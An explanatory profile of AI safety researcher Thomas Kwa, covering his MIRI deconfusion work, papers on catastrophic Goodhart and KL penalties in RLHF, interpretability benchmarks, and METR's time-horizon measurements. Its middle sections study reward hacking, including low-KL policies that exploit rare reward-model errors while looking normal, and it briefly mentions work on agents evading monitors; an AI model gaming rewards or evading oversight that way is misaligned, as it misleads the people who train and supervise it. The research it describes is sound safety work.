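# Thomas Kwa: research career from MIRI to METR and OpenAI

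## Who Thomas Kwa is, and the career in outline

Thomas Kwa is a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep increasingly capable artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Kwa's best-known work is the time horizon paper, published in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, with Kwa as a lead author. The paper measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The time horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially, and the chart showing this growth circulated widely outside the research field.

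Since about 31 August 2026 Kwa has worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The job there is to measure how far AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In outline, the career so far:

- Before MIRI (no public dates): computer science at Caltech, the California Institute of Technology.
- September 2022 to September 2023: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), full-time until March 2023 and part-time afterwards, on a conceptual project about how advanced AI might reason.
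- Late 2023 to late 2024: interpretability (the study of what a neural network computes internally) and other empirical work with the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, partly through the MATS training programme. In the same period Kwa turned earlier results on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to come apart from its goal under optimisation, into a conference paper.
- About the end of 2024 to August 2026: METR, for about 1.7 years.
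- From about 31 August 2026: OpenAI, as a member of technical staff.

Kwa gave the MIRI dates himself in a public conversation on the discussion site LessWrong, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The college and the order of the next two steps come from METR's staff page, *Thomas Kwa*. The METR starting date of December 2024 is an estimate, counted back 1.7 years from the end of August 2026, so it could be off by a month or so.

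### What the four organisations do

Much of this work concerns AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. This is hard because training rewards behaviour that looks good to the person or program scoring it, and a system can learn to produce such behaviour without acquiring the intended aim. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley founded in 2000, worked on this problem before almost anyone else. For most of its history, its researchers looked for mathematical and conceptual foundations because they believed nobody could safely build a mind smarter than a human without first understanding what goals and reasoning are. Since 2024 MIRI has put most of its effort into public communication and policy, so the kind of job Kwa had there is now much rarer.

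MATS pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors for a few months of supervised research. Each mentor runs a "stream" and picks its members. Kwa applied to five streams in November 2023, and by early December had been accepted by Garriga-Alonso and Alex Turner and rejected by two others, according to *Thomas Kwa's research journal*. METR's staff page lists the interpretability work simply as done through MATS, but according to the journal, Kwa and Garriga-Alonso were already collaborating before Kwa applied.

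METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) split off in 2023 from another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Its main work is capability evaluation, in which researchers give an AI system tasks and the tools to attempt them, then record what it manages to do. They focus most on abilities that would make a system dangerous if it were misaligned or in the wrong hands. A capability score doesn't show whether a system is aligned, because both strong and weak systems can behave well or badly.

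METR has recently turned its attention to models' ability to do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's evaluations of public models' capabilities in this area, which are also getting harder to measure, according to the full title. METR has also begun to look inside companies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a months-long METR investigation, with deep access, into how much Anthropic's own models speed up its work. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

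This process, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A speed-up alone does not make the process self-sustaining. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research, so that a year's progress takes six months. Those six months yield better AI, which speeds up the next stretch, but the remaining problems may also be harder than the ones just solved. If the gains outrun the growing difficulty, each stretch is shorter than the last; otherwise the acceleration fades, leaving a useful but limited boost. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself in a July 2026 note on METR's list of research notes. The same list includes a note by Kwa from that month on researcher uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's effective work, so the subject of the OpenAI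 job was not new to Kwa.

Unlike the other three, OpenAI builds the systems in question. It trains and sells the GPT models, and RSI is close to being a company goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives as an aim to "safely build an automated AI researcher". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, highlighted the company's figure that AI agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. That ratio does not imply a three- or fourfold uplift, because agents may spend a day on things no researcher would have spent a day on. A large part of measuring RSI is turning such figures into estimates of real acceleration. OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), combines several kinds of evidence, including agent usage, where researchers spend their time,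 lines of code changed and experiments run.

### The route into AI safety

Kwa's public writing goes back to 2020, and at first it has little to do with AI. On 22 March that year Kwa opened a page for brief posts on LessWrong, *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* (2020). Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum from around the same time show that Kwa already knew effective altruism well. Members of this movement use evidence and quantitative reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In one comment Kwa writes as "a university student who has read a lot of EA material" and answers questions about companies that give away a product for each one they sell. Kwa guessed that such schemes were at least ten times less effective than many of the causes effective altruists favour, arguing partly that a poor family would tend to buy a pair of glasses if it were worth far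 more to them than its price, so giving away glasses can't easily do much better than giving away the cash.

A second comment from this period looks a lot like Kwa's later work. Kwa had joined the mentors' group of the Stanford Arete Fellowship, an introductory course in effective altruism, where someone shared a 2018 report that scored the welfare of wild chimpanzees above that of people in India. Kwa thought this could be either a surprising truth or a flaw in the method, read the full report, and wrote to one of its authors. Kwa's main complaint was that the report marked people in India down for their high rate of diagnosed disability. The world has spent billions more on diagnosing humans than on diagnosing chimpanzees, so part of the gap in scores came from the difference in diagnosis. Kwa also suggested that the comparison lacked a control group, since there are no "wealthy industrialized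 chimps", a phrase Kwa credited to a fellow mentor, to compare the wild ones with.

There is little about AI in any of this. Existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) appears as one of three main branches of effective altruism, alongside global poverty and animal welfare, and Kwa shows no particular preference for it. That had changed by the spring of 2022. Kwa's LessWrong profile lists three technical posts from that year: *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions* (May), *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* (July) and *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (September).

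The result in the May title gives a fair idea of the theory Kwa was reading just before his time at MIRI. Alignment researchers have long argued about whether a sufficiently capable AI must behave like an agent that assigns probabilities to outcomes and maximises expected utility (the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are). One argument that it must starts from a much weaker assumption, that the agent doesn't waste anything.

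A doctor sees a test result and must decide whether to treat the patient. If the patient is sick, treatment is worth 10 and no treatment is worth 0. If the patient is healthy, treatment is worth 6, because of side effects, and no treatment is worth 8. The four possible worlds are sick or healthy, with a positive or a negative test. A policy, such as "treat only after a positive test", determines the payoff in each world. It is Pareto-efficient if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.

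A standard theorem from convex geometry now does most of the work. For any Pareto-efficient policy there is a set of positive weights, one for each world, such that the policy maximises the weighted sum of payoffs. (The alternatives have to include random mixtures of policies, or the theorem can fail.) Scale the weights to add up to one and they behave like probabilities. The "conditional" part follows because the action after a positive test makes no difference in the worlds where the test is negative. The sum therefore splits into one piece for each test result, and the doctor maximises each piece separately. After a positive test, with p standing for the weight on "sick" as a share of the positive-test worlds, treating is the better choice when

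10p + 6(1 − p) ≥ 8(1 − p),

which comes to p ≥ 1/6. A doctor who treats only after positive tests thus acts as if the chance of illness were at least one in six after a positive result and at most one in six after a negative one, and may never have thought about probability at all.

The theorem guarantees only that probabilities and utilities can *describe* an efficient agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent has anything like them inside, which is what one would want to know about a neural network. Choices also reveal only the products of weight and payoff, a further limit that the July title fits. Halving the weights on the "sick" worlds and doubling the payoffs there leaves every decision the same, so an observer can't separate what the doctor believes from what the doctor values by behaviour alone.

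Kwa's September post describes ways an alignment plan based on shard theory, a rival view, could fail. Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed, holds that training gives an AI many context-dependent drives ("shards") rather than one overall goal. A plan based on it would try to instill the right drives early. The post evidently didn't harm Kwa's relationship with Turner, who offered Kwa the MATS place a year later.

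There seems to be no public first-hand account of how Kwa became interested in AI safety. In the conversation with Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa did explain the decision to join MIRI. Kwa was impressed with Vivek Hebbar, who was starting a team there, and saw a small chance that Hebbar's collaboration with the MIRI researcher Nate Soares would produce something very valuable. This doesn't explain why Kwa moved from studying charity cost-effectiveness to alignment theory sometime between 2020 and 2022. Effective altruism is the obvious candidate, since the movement has led many people into AI safety, but in Kwa's case this is an inference from the order of events.

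### Where the sources conflict

Online sources list several different jobs for Kwa, each presumably correct when Kwa or METR wrote it. A June 2026 copy of METR's staff page lists Kwa on the technical staff. A profile on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, lists Kwa as an engineer at METR. One copy of Kwa's Effective Altruism Forum profile gives "Mechinterp researcher under Adrià Garriga-Alonso", and another still lists Kwa as a research contractor at MIRI.

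Kwa's LessWrong profile from September 2026, which lists "Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI", is the most reliable one because it is the most recent and Kwa wrote it. It also fits the other dates. METR's page still listed Kwa in a copy from 25 August. On 6 September, in a comment on the LessWrong link to *Research acceleration*, Kwa mentioned having joined OpenAI the week before, so Kwa probably started on or very near Monday 31 August.

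Two other lines on that profile could mislead. One gives Kwa's former title as "Head of linear regression at METR", which Kwa marks as a joke. (The time horizon chart is essentially a straight line fitted to the logarithms of task lengths.) The other lists OpenAI's September report among Kwa's posts, but Kwa only shared the link, and commented that most of the content already existed and that Kwa "didn't contribute much".

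No public information up to early December 2026 suggests that Kwa has changed roles since then. Kwa is not among the eleven contributors to METR's November update, as expected after the move. The day-to-day work may differ from the job description. Soon after starting, Kwa expected to spend most of the first few weeks on matters more urgent than RSI metrics.

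## From MIRI's conceptual research to checkable results, 2022 to 2024

The MIRI team that Kwa joined in September 2022 had two other members, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen arrived from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Nate Soares mentored the team loosely, talking with them for around four hours a day in about one week out of six.

Their first goal was to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a point at which an AI system's abilities spread to new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Suppose developers train a system to be helpful and honest on every task they can check, and it then becomes much more capable. Its skill at planning may carry over to tasks nobody checked, because good plans work for similar reasons everywhere, but its honesty may not, because it was only as reliable as the checks. In the conversation that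 Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa described the sharp left turn as an observation that capabilities generalise further than alignment under some conditions, and that realistic designs for very capable AI will probably meet those conditions. Kwa did not consider it a well-defined failure mode, and gave Soares's original account less than an 80% chance of being basically true.

The aim later widened to understanding idealised goal-directed reasoning. This is deconfusion research, conceptual work meant to turn a vague problem into one precise enough to solve. In an example Gillen gave, the work began as a search for the simplest possible model of an agent that learns more about the world without the meaning of its goal changing. Gillen tried an agent whose picture of the world is a Bayes net (a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them), because one can replace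 part of such a diagram with a more detailed version and leave the goal mostly unchanged. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which raised problems MIRI had studied years before. Gillen patched a few of them and came away with more respect for the older work, but no new insight for the field.

Kwa had hoped that the project with Hebbar and Soares would get more than 20% of the way to an aligned AI, find failure modes that everyone else had missed, or at least produce a clear account of Soares's views. Another possible success was that the team would become much better at alignment research, which Kwa thought was the closest to coming true. By March 2023, Kwa had concluded that the project wasn't generating enough concrete problems, and went part-time.

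### The dispute over method

In most of its attempts, the team took up a problem, found after a few days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it having learned little. Because there were long gaps between sessions with Soares, the team could spend months working in the wrong direction, and Barnett agreed that they often had. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, but nobody else on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience. Soares also thought in terms and analogies that the team found hard to follow.

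Kwa thought secrecy had made all this worse. Soares kept most of his detailed models of AI to himself because he considered them close to insights that would make AI more capable, and the team needed his approval to share the rest outside the project. Because the team was trying to absorb his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which of their own ideas they were free to discuss, so they discussed very few. The fear was that the mindset would spread through the alignment field to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa came to believe that the team had too little evidence for this and could have stayed open until they produced something impressive. When they talked to an outside researcher, he raised enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if they had talked to him earlier.

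Soares replied near the end of the published conversation, after skimming it. He said he had never offered the team ordinary mentorship. Hebbar had asked for it, but Soares had been happy to provide money and reluctant to provide much attention, so they had settled on occasional sessions. Kwa had hoped to learn the abstract skills by studying the weights of a small language model. Soares would have liked that to work but didn't see how it could. He wrote that if he had known a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small model, he would have been doing them. If Soares is right, the team had few concrete problems because of the subject itself, and better management wouldn't have fixed that.

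Gillen found Kwa's complaint odd for a related reason. Gillen saw turning confusion into concrete problems as a large part of what they were there to learn, and thought they had done it quite a number of times. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction from that June and found it concrete enough. Kwa answered that people should practise a skill on problems where they succeed at least half the time, and that the team fell short of that.

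Everyone roughly agrees about the project's output. Even Gillen, whose experience was strongly positive, called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. This seems like good evidence that a group of beginners with an occasional mentor shouldn't expect to succeed at such work, but much weaker evidence that nobody should try it.

Kwa also argued, tentatively, that alignment researchers need more data about neural networks more than they need better concepts. Theorists of the 1940s and 1950s made little progress reasoning about heredity from first principles, whereas X-ray data revealed the structure of DNA, and Kwa suggested that intelligence might be similar. The LessWrong user aysja, who had studied neuroscience, disagreed, arguing that a century of increasingly detailed data in that field has produced little understanding. Aysja argued that researchers need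 theory to know which facts are worth collecting, and that even the discoverers of DNA's structure credited Schrödinger's theoretical prediction that the hereditary molecule would be an "aperiodic crystal". Kwa had also suggested that relativity would have been easy to find with modern data, but withdrew that claim after aysja's comment. Kwa's revised view was that fields lack theory when they are young and lack experiments and engineering once they mature. The two therefore disagree mainly about which stage AI is in.

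For the next project, Kwa wanted problems that were "clean in a computer science way and also tractable". One was already under way.

### When selecting on a flawed measure stops working

In May 2023 Kwa and Drake Thomas published *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which examines how hard one should optimise for a flawed measurement. Let V be the true value of an outcome, X the error in measuring it, and U = V + X the observed score. Optimising means picking outcomes whose score is above a high threshold t. The paper studies the average V of those outcomes.

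If V and X are independent and both follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution, the average V keeps increasing as t rises. Extreme values of a normal variable are so rare that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A very high total therefore most likely comes from a fairly high V plus a fairly high X. Heavy-tailed variables have extreme values much more often than an exponential distribution would, so with them a very high total most likely comes from one enormous term and one ordinary one. If the error X has the heavier tail, the enormous term is nearly always X.

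Kwa and Drake Thomas proved that in this case the average V falls all the way back to what it would be with no selection at all. The conditions are:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two draws exceeds a large number about twice as often as a single draw does, which means that one draw is doing all the work.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail: P(V > t)/P(X > t) shrinks faster than 1/tᵖ for some p above 1.

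If instead the tail of X is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as t rises.

One reviewer liked the mathematics but found the independence assumption implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world full of artificial smiling faces, and random noise doesn't behave like that. Another reader objected that ending up where you started is not a catastrophe. The word comes from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. The objection to independence is more serious. Kwa and Drake Thomas came to see the assumption as the weakest part of the work, and removed it from the main result in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024).

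### Why a KL penalty can fail

That follow-up grew into a paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which Kwa and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model is always somewhat wrong, so developers also penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from where it started. Training maximises

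average U − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model which stays close to its starting behaviour can't exploit the reward model's errors very much.

KL is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. The logarithm causes the problem because it turns even huge ratios into small numbers. If an output becomes a million times more likely, the logarithm of that ratio is only about 13.8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), so if the output is still rare, it adds very little to the average.

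Suppose the error has P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, which gives it an average of 2. Outputs with an error above 10,000 have a total probability of q = 10⁻⁸. Training now raises this to e = 0.01, scaling all of these outputs up equally and everything else down slightly. Under this distribution, the average error above any threshold is twice the threshold, so this part adds 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 to the average error. The cost is

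KL = e ln(e/q) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 = 0.128 nats.

For comparison, writing two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one gives a KL of about 0.19 nats. If the threshold rises to 10⁶ and e falls to 0.001, the contribution to the average error rises to 2,000, while the KL falls to about 0.020 nats. Continuing this way can make the average error arbitrarily large and the KL arbitrarily close to zero, so no choice of β prevents it. This doesn't work with a light tail. If P(X > x) = exp(−x), an average error of 200 requires a KL of at least 194 nats.

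If the true value V is light-tailed, a KL near zero keeps its average close to where it started, so the chatbot becomes no more useful even though its score rises sharply. This failure would also be hard to notice, because the second policy above behaves normally 99.9% of the time.

This shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought that in ordinary training both the reward and the KL would more likely keep growing, possibly with V growing too. They were more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed level. When most of the reward comes from rare, extreme errors, letting the ordinary answers get worse reduces the reward very little and leaves room within the fixed KL for more extreme errors.

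When error is light-tailed and independent of V, the penalty does work. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. True value ends up just where it would be if the reward had no error. If V starts out as a standard normal variable, for example, its average rises to 1/β, so weakening the penalty gives as much V as one likes. (The tails have to be thin enough for these weights to have a finite total.)

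Independence between the error X and the true value V matters more than one might expect. Suppose V is standard normal, and X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed, averages zero at every level of V, and is zero for the best outputs. But hard selection on the score picks mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and V stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The limit should be 1, because selection favours the highest V among the noisy outputs, but V still stops growing, as they argue.

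### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, whose distribution was ambiguous. This exception matters less because RLHF doesn't start from a model that produces random tokens.

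Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking chatbots. The best one scored only about 2.2 and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would need 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise average reward by about 0.026, a much worse trade-off than in the worked example. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and it measured reward rather than error, but it is still decent evidence that these two models don't have the problem.

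It also leaves a puzzle, because Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already found that optimising too hard against small reward models makes true quality fall. This could not happen if error were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because error and quality are dependent, as the reviewer had suspected about Goodhart's law in general. So the failures people observe in RLHF probably come from the case that these theorems cover least well. The heavy-tailed result looks more like a warning about future rewards with no natural ceiling, such as an agent's profits. An agent trained to maximise its expected wealth might do best with a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account.

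Capping the reward is one remedy, but it leaves a trading agent with no incentive to avoid huge losses. Changing the penalty seems more promising. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replaced KL with chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the worked example, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to about 1,000,000 between the two policies, while KL falls. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that with this penalty, improving a proxy guarantees some improvement in the true reward, provided the two correlate under the starting policy. They compared policies by the states they reach as well as the actions they take, and got better true reward than with the usual penalty in four settings, including traffic control and RLHF. According to a later comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the new policy can't become exponentially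 more likely to reach any state, so the method probably helps only when the starting model is already capable.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Kwa's result in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* and prove that Rényi divergences, another family that penalizes large ratios more than KL does, keep the expected reward finite. Their theory covers tails like exp(−√x) but not power laws such as the 1/x² above.

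### Checking explanations of neural networks

Interpretability results are also hard to check. Researchers study a network's internals and propose an explanation of how it works, but usually nobody knows the correct explanation. Kwa co-wrote two papers about this problem in 2024.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used explanations of how neural networks work to prove how accurate they are. Jason Gross led the project, and his co-authors were Rajashree Agrawal, Kwa, Euan Ong, Chun Hei Yip, Alex Gibson, Soufiane Noubir and Lawrence Chan. They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but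 takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases one can safely group together.

Kwa and Ong contributed substantially to the "cubic" proof, which uses a modest part of the explanation of how the model works. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees that the model is at least 95.3% accurate. Proofs that use the whole explanation take around 2²¹ operations but guarantee only about 70% accuracy at best. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

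The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no known structure. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, and over several components this worst case grows until the guarantee is worthless, even if the real errors are tiny. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to prove things about large models. The method may be more useful for grading explanations found by other means, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it.

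The second paper, *InterpBench* (2024), came out of Kwa's time in MATS with Garriga-Alonso. Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin, Kwa and Garriga-Alonso built 86 small transformers whose "circuits", the parts that do the computation, are known in advance, so that researchers can test whether their methods find them. An existing tool could compile a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of ordinary trained networks. The four instead trained ordinary-looking networks to follow a chosen circuit.

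The training runs the network on one input, replaces one component's activity with that component's activity on another input, and rewards the network if its output changes as the circuit predicts. Kwa wrote the first implementation of this existing technique. The technique never replaces the activity of components outside the circuit, so the network can do some of the computation there undetected. The team's stricter version replaces that activity too, and penalises any resulting change in the output.

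On 16 of these networks, the circuit-finding method ACDC clearly beat the older subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand showed little difference. A third method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues argue, perhaps too strongly, that a method which fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. They also found that their training leaves unusually small gradients. This could put gradient-based methods such as subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, so part of the ranking may come from how they built the benchmark.

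## Measuring AI progress at METR, 2025 to 2026

At METR, Kwa moved from studying the internals of neural networks to measuring what AI systems can do. Researchers usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but new models master each one so quickly that it covers only a few years of progress. A test hard enough for a 2025 model can't measure GPT-2, which fails all of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) avoids this problem by rating each task according to how long a skilled human takes to complete it.

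The paper has 26 authors. Kwa and Ben West are equal first authors, and Kwa is the corresponding author of the later version. Their collaborators included Joel Becker, Megan Kinniment, Nate Rush, David Rein, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes, and Lawrence Chan, who had also worked on the compact-proofs paper. In August 2025 Kwa and Vincent Cheng also published work through METR on whether AI agents can evade the systems that monitor them.

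### How the time horizon method works

The team put together 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take humans between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems take eight hours each. The team also wrote 66 tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 fail at nearly everything longer. The shortest tasks include picking out the shell script from four files, and the longest include writing custom graphics-chip code to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

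Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then attempted most of the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times its successful human attempts took, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate. AI agents (a model plus software that lets it run commands) tried each task about eight times, and the team marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

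For each agent, the team then fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. For an agent with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task must be ln 4/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below the horizon, or about 12 minutes long. The models in the paper had similar gaps, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

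The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but it isn't reliable at such a high success rate. Kwa later estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them broken.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. In the first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The later version added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2. Its estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

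Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks suit AI unusually well, every horizon comes out too high by a similar factor, which shifts the line but doesn't change its slope. Even a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by just under two years. They extended the line to predict that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

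Kwa and his coauthors also checked whether the trend held on messier tasks. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate as on cleaner ones. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. The agents' success was consistent with the contractors' times, so a time horizon is closer to what a capable newcomer could do than an established employee.

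### Newer estimates

Models soon outgrew the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks and more than twice as many (31 instead of 14) that take humans at least eight hours. These are some of the old and new 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
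| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had reused its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which means the measured speed of AI progress depends partly on which tasks researchers write.

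The new tasks also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that guess already looked much too low. In May METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of estimates, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

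The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did much worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

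### Misreadings and criticisms

Kwa wrote a list of limitations, which METR (2026) published in January, because many people overstated the precision of the measurements or drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, but people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. The AI is usually much faster. The figure also doesn't mean that an AI can safely be given every task that takes a human less than five hours. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and when a more capable AI fails, it may fail in ways that take longer to fix.

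Other critics thought METR had too little data. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of the original tasks were of that length. A model that happened to be good at a few of those tasks would get a much longer measured horizon. Kwa mostly agreed about individual models, and had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But Kwa argued that the trend covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of task lengths, so even sizeable errors in timing hardly change its slope. Kwa did take seriously a point from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the long tasks have no human timings. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. If the estimates for the untimed tasks are consistently too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong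 too.

The choice of curve also affects the estimates. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also described an error in the fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Kwa had already recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks, and gave simplicity and computing time among the reasons for not using one.

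Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted such a curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may come from the scale, though this wouldn't explain why growth has stayed fast since.

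The hardest criticism to answer is that results on METR's tasks may not carry over to real work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, and developers train their models on tasks with both properties. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complained that people still share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

Kwa helped extend the method beyond software in a July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied it to nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. According to METR, horizons in these areas generally grew at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling. The lengths of the horizons differed widely, though. Kwa said that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times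 shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. Kwa also didn't know why the AI's success rate on an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs had no relation to a job's price, which should track the hours it takes.

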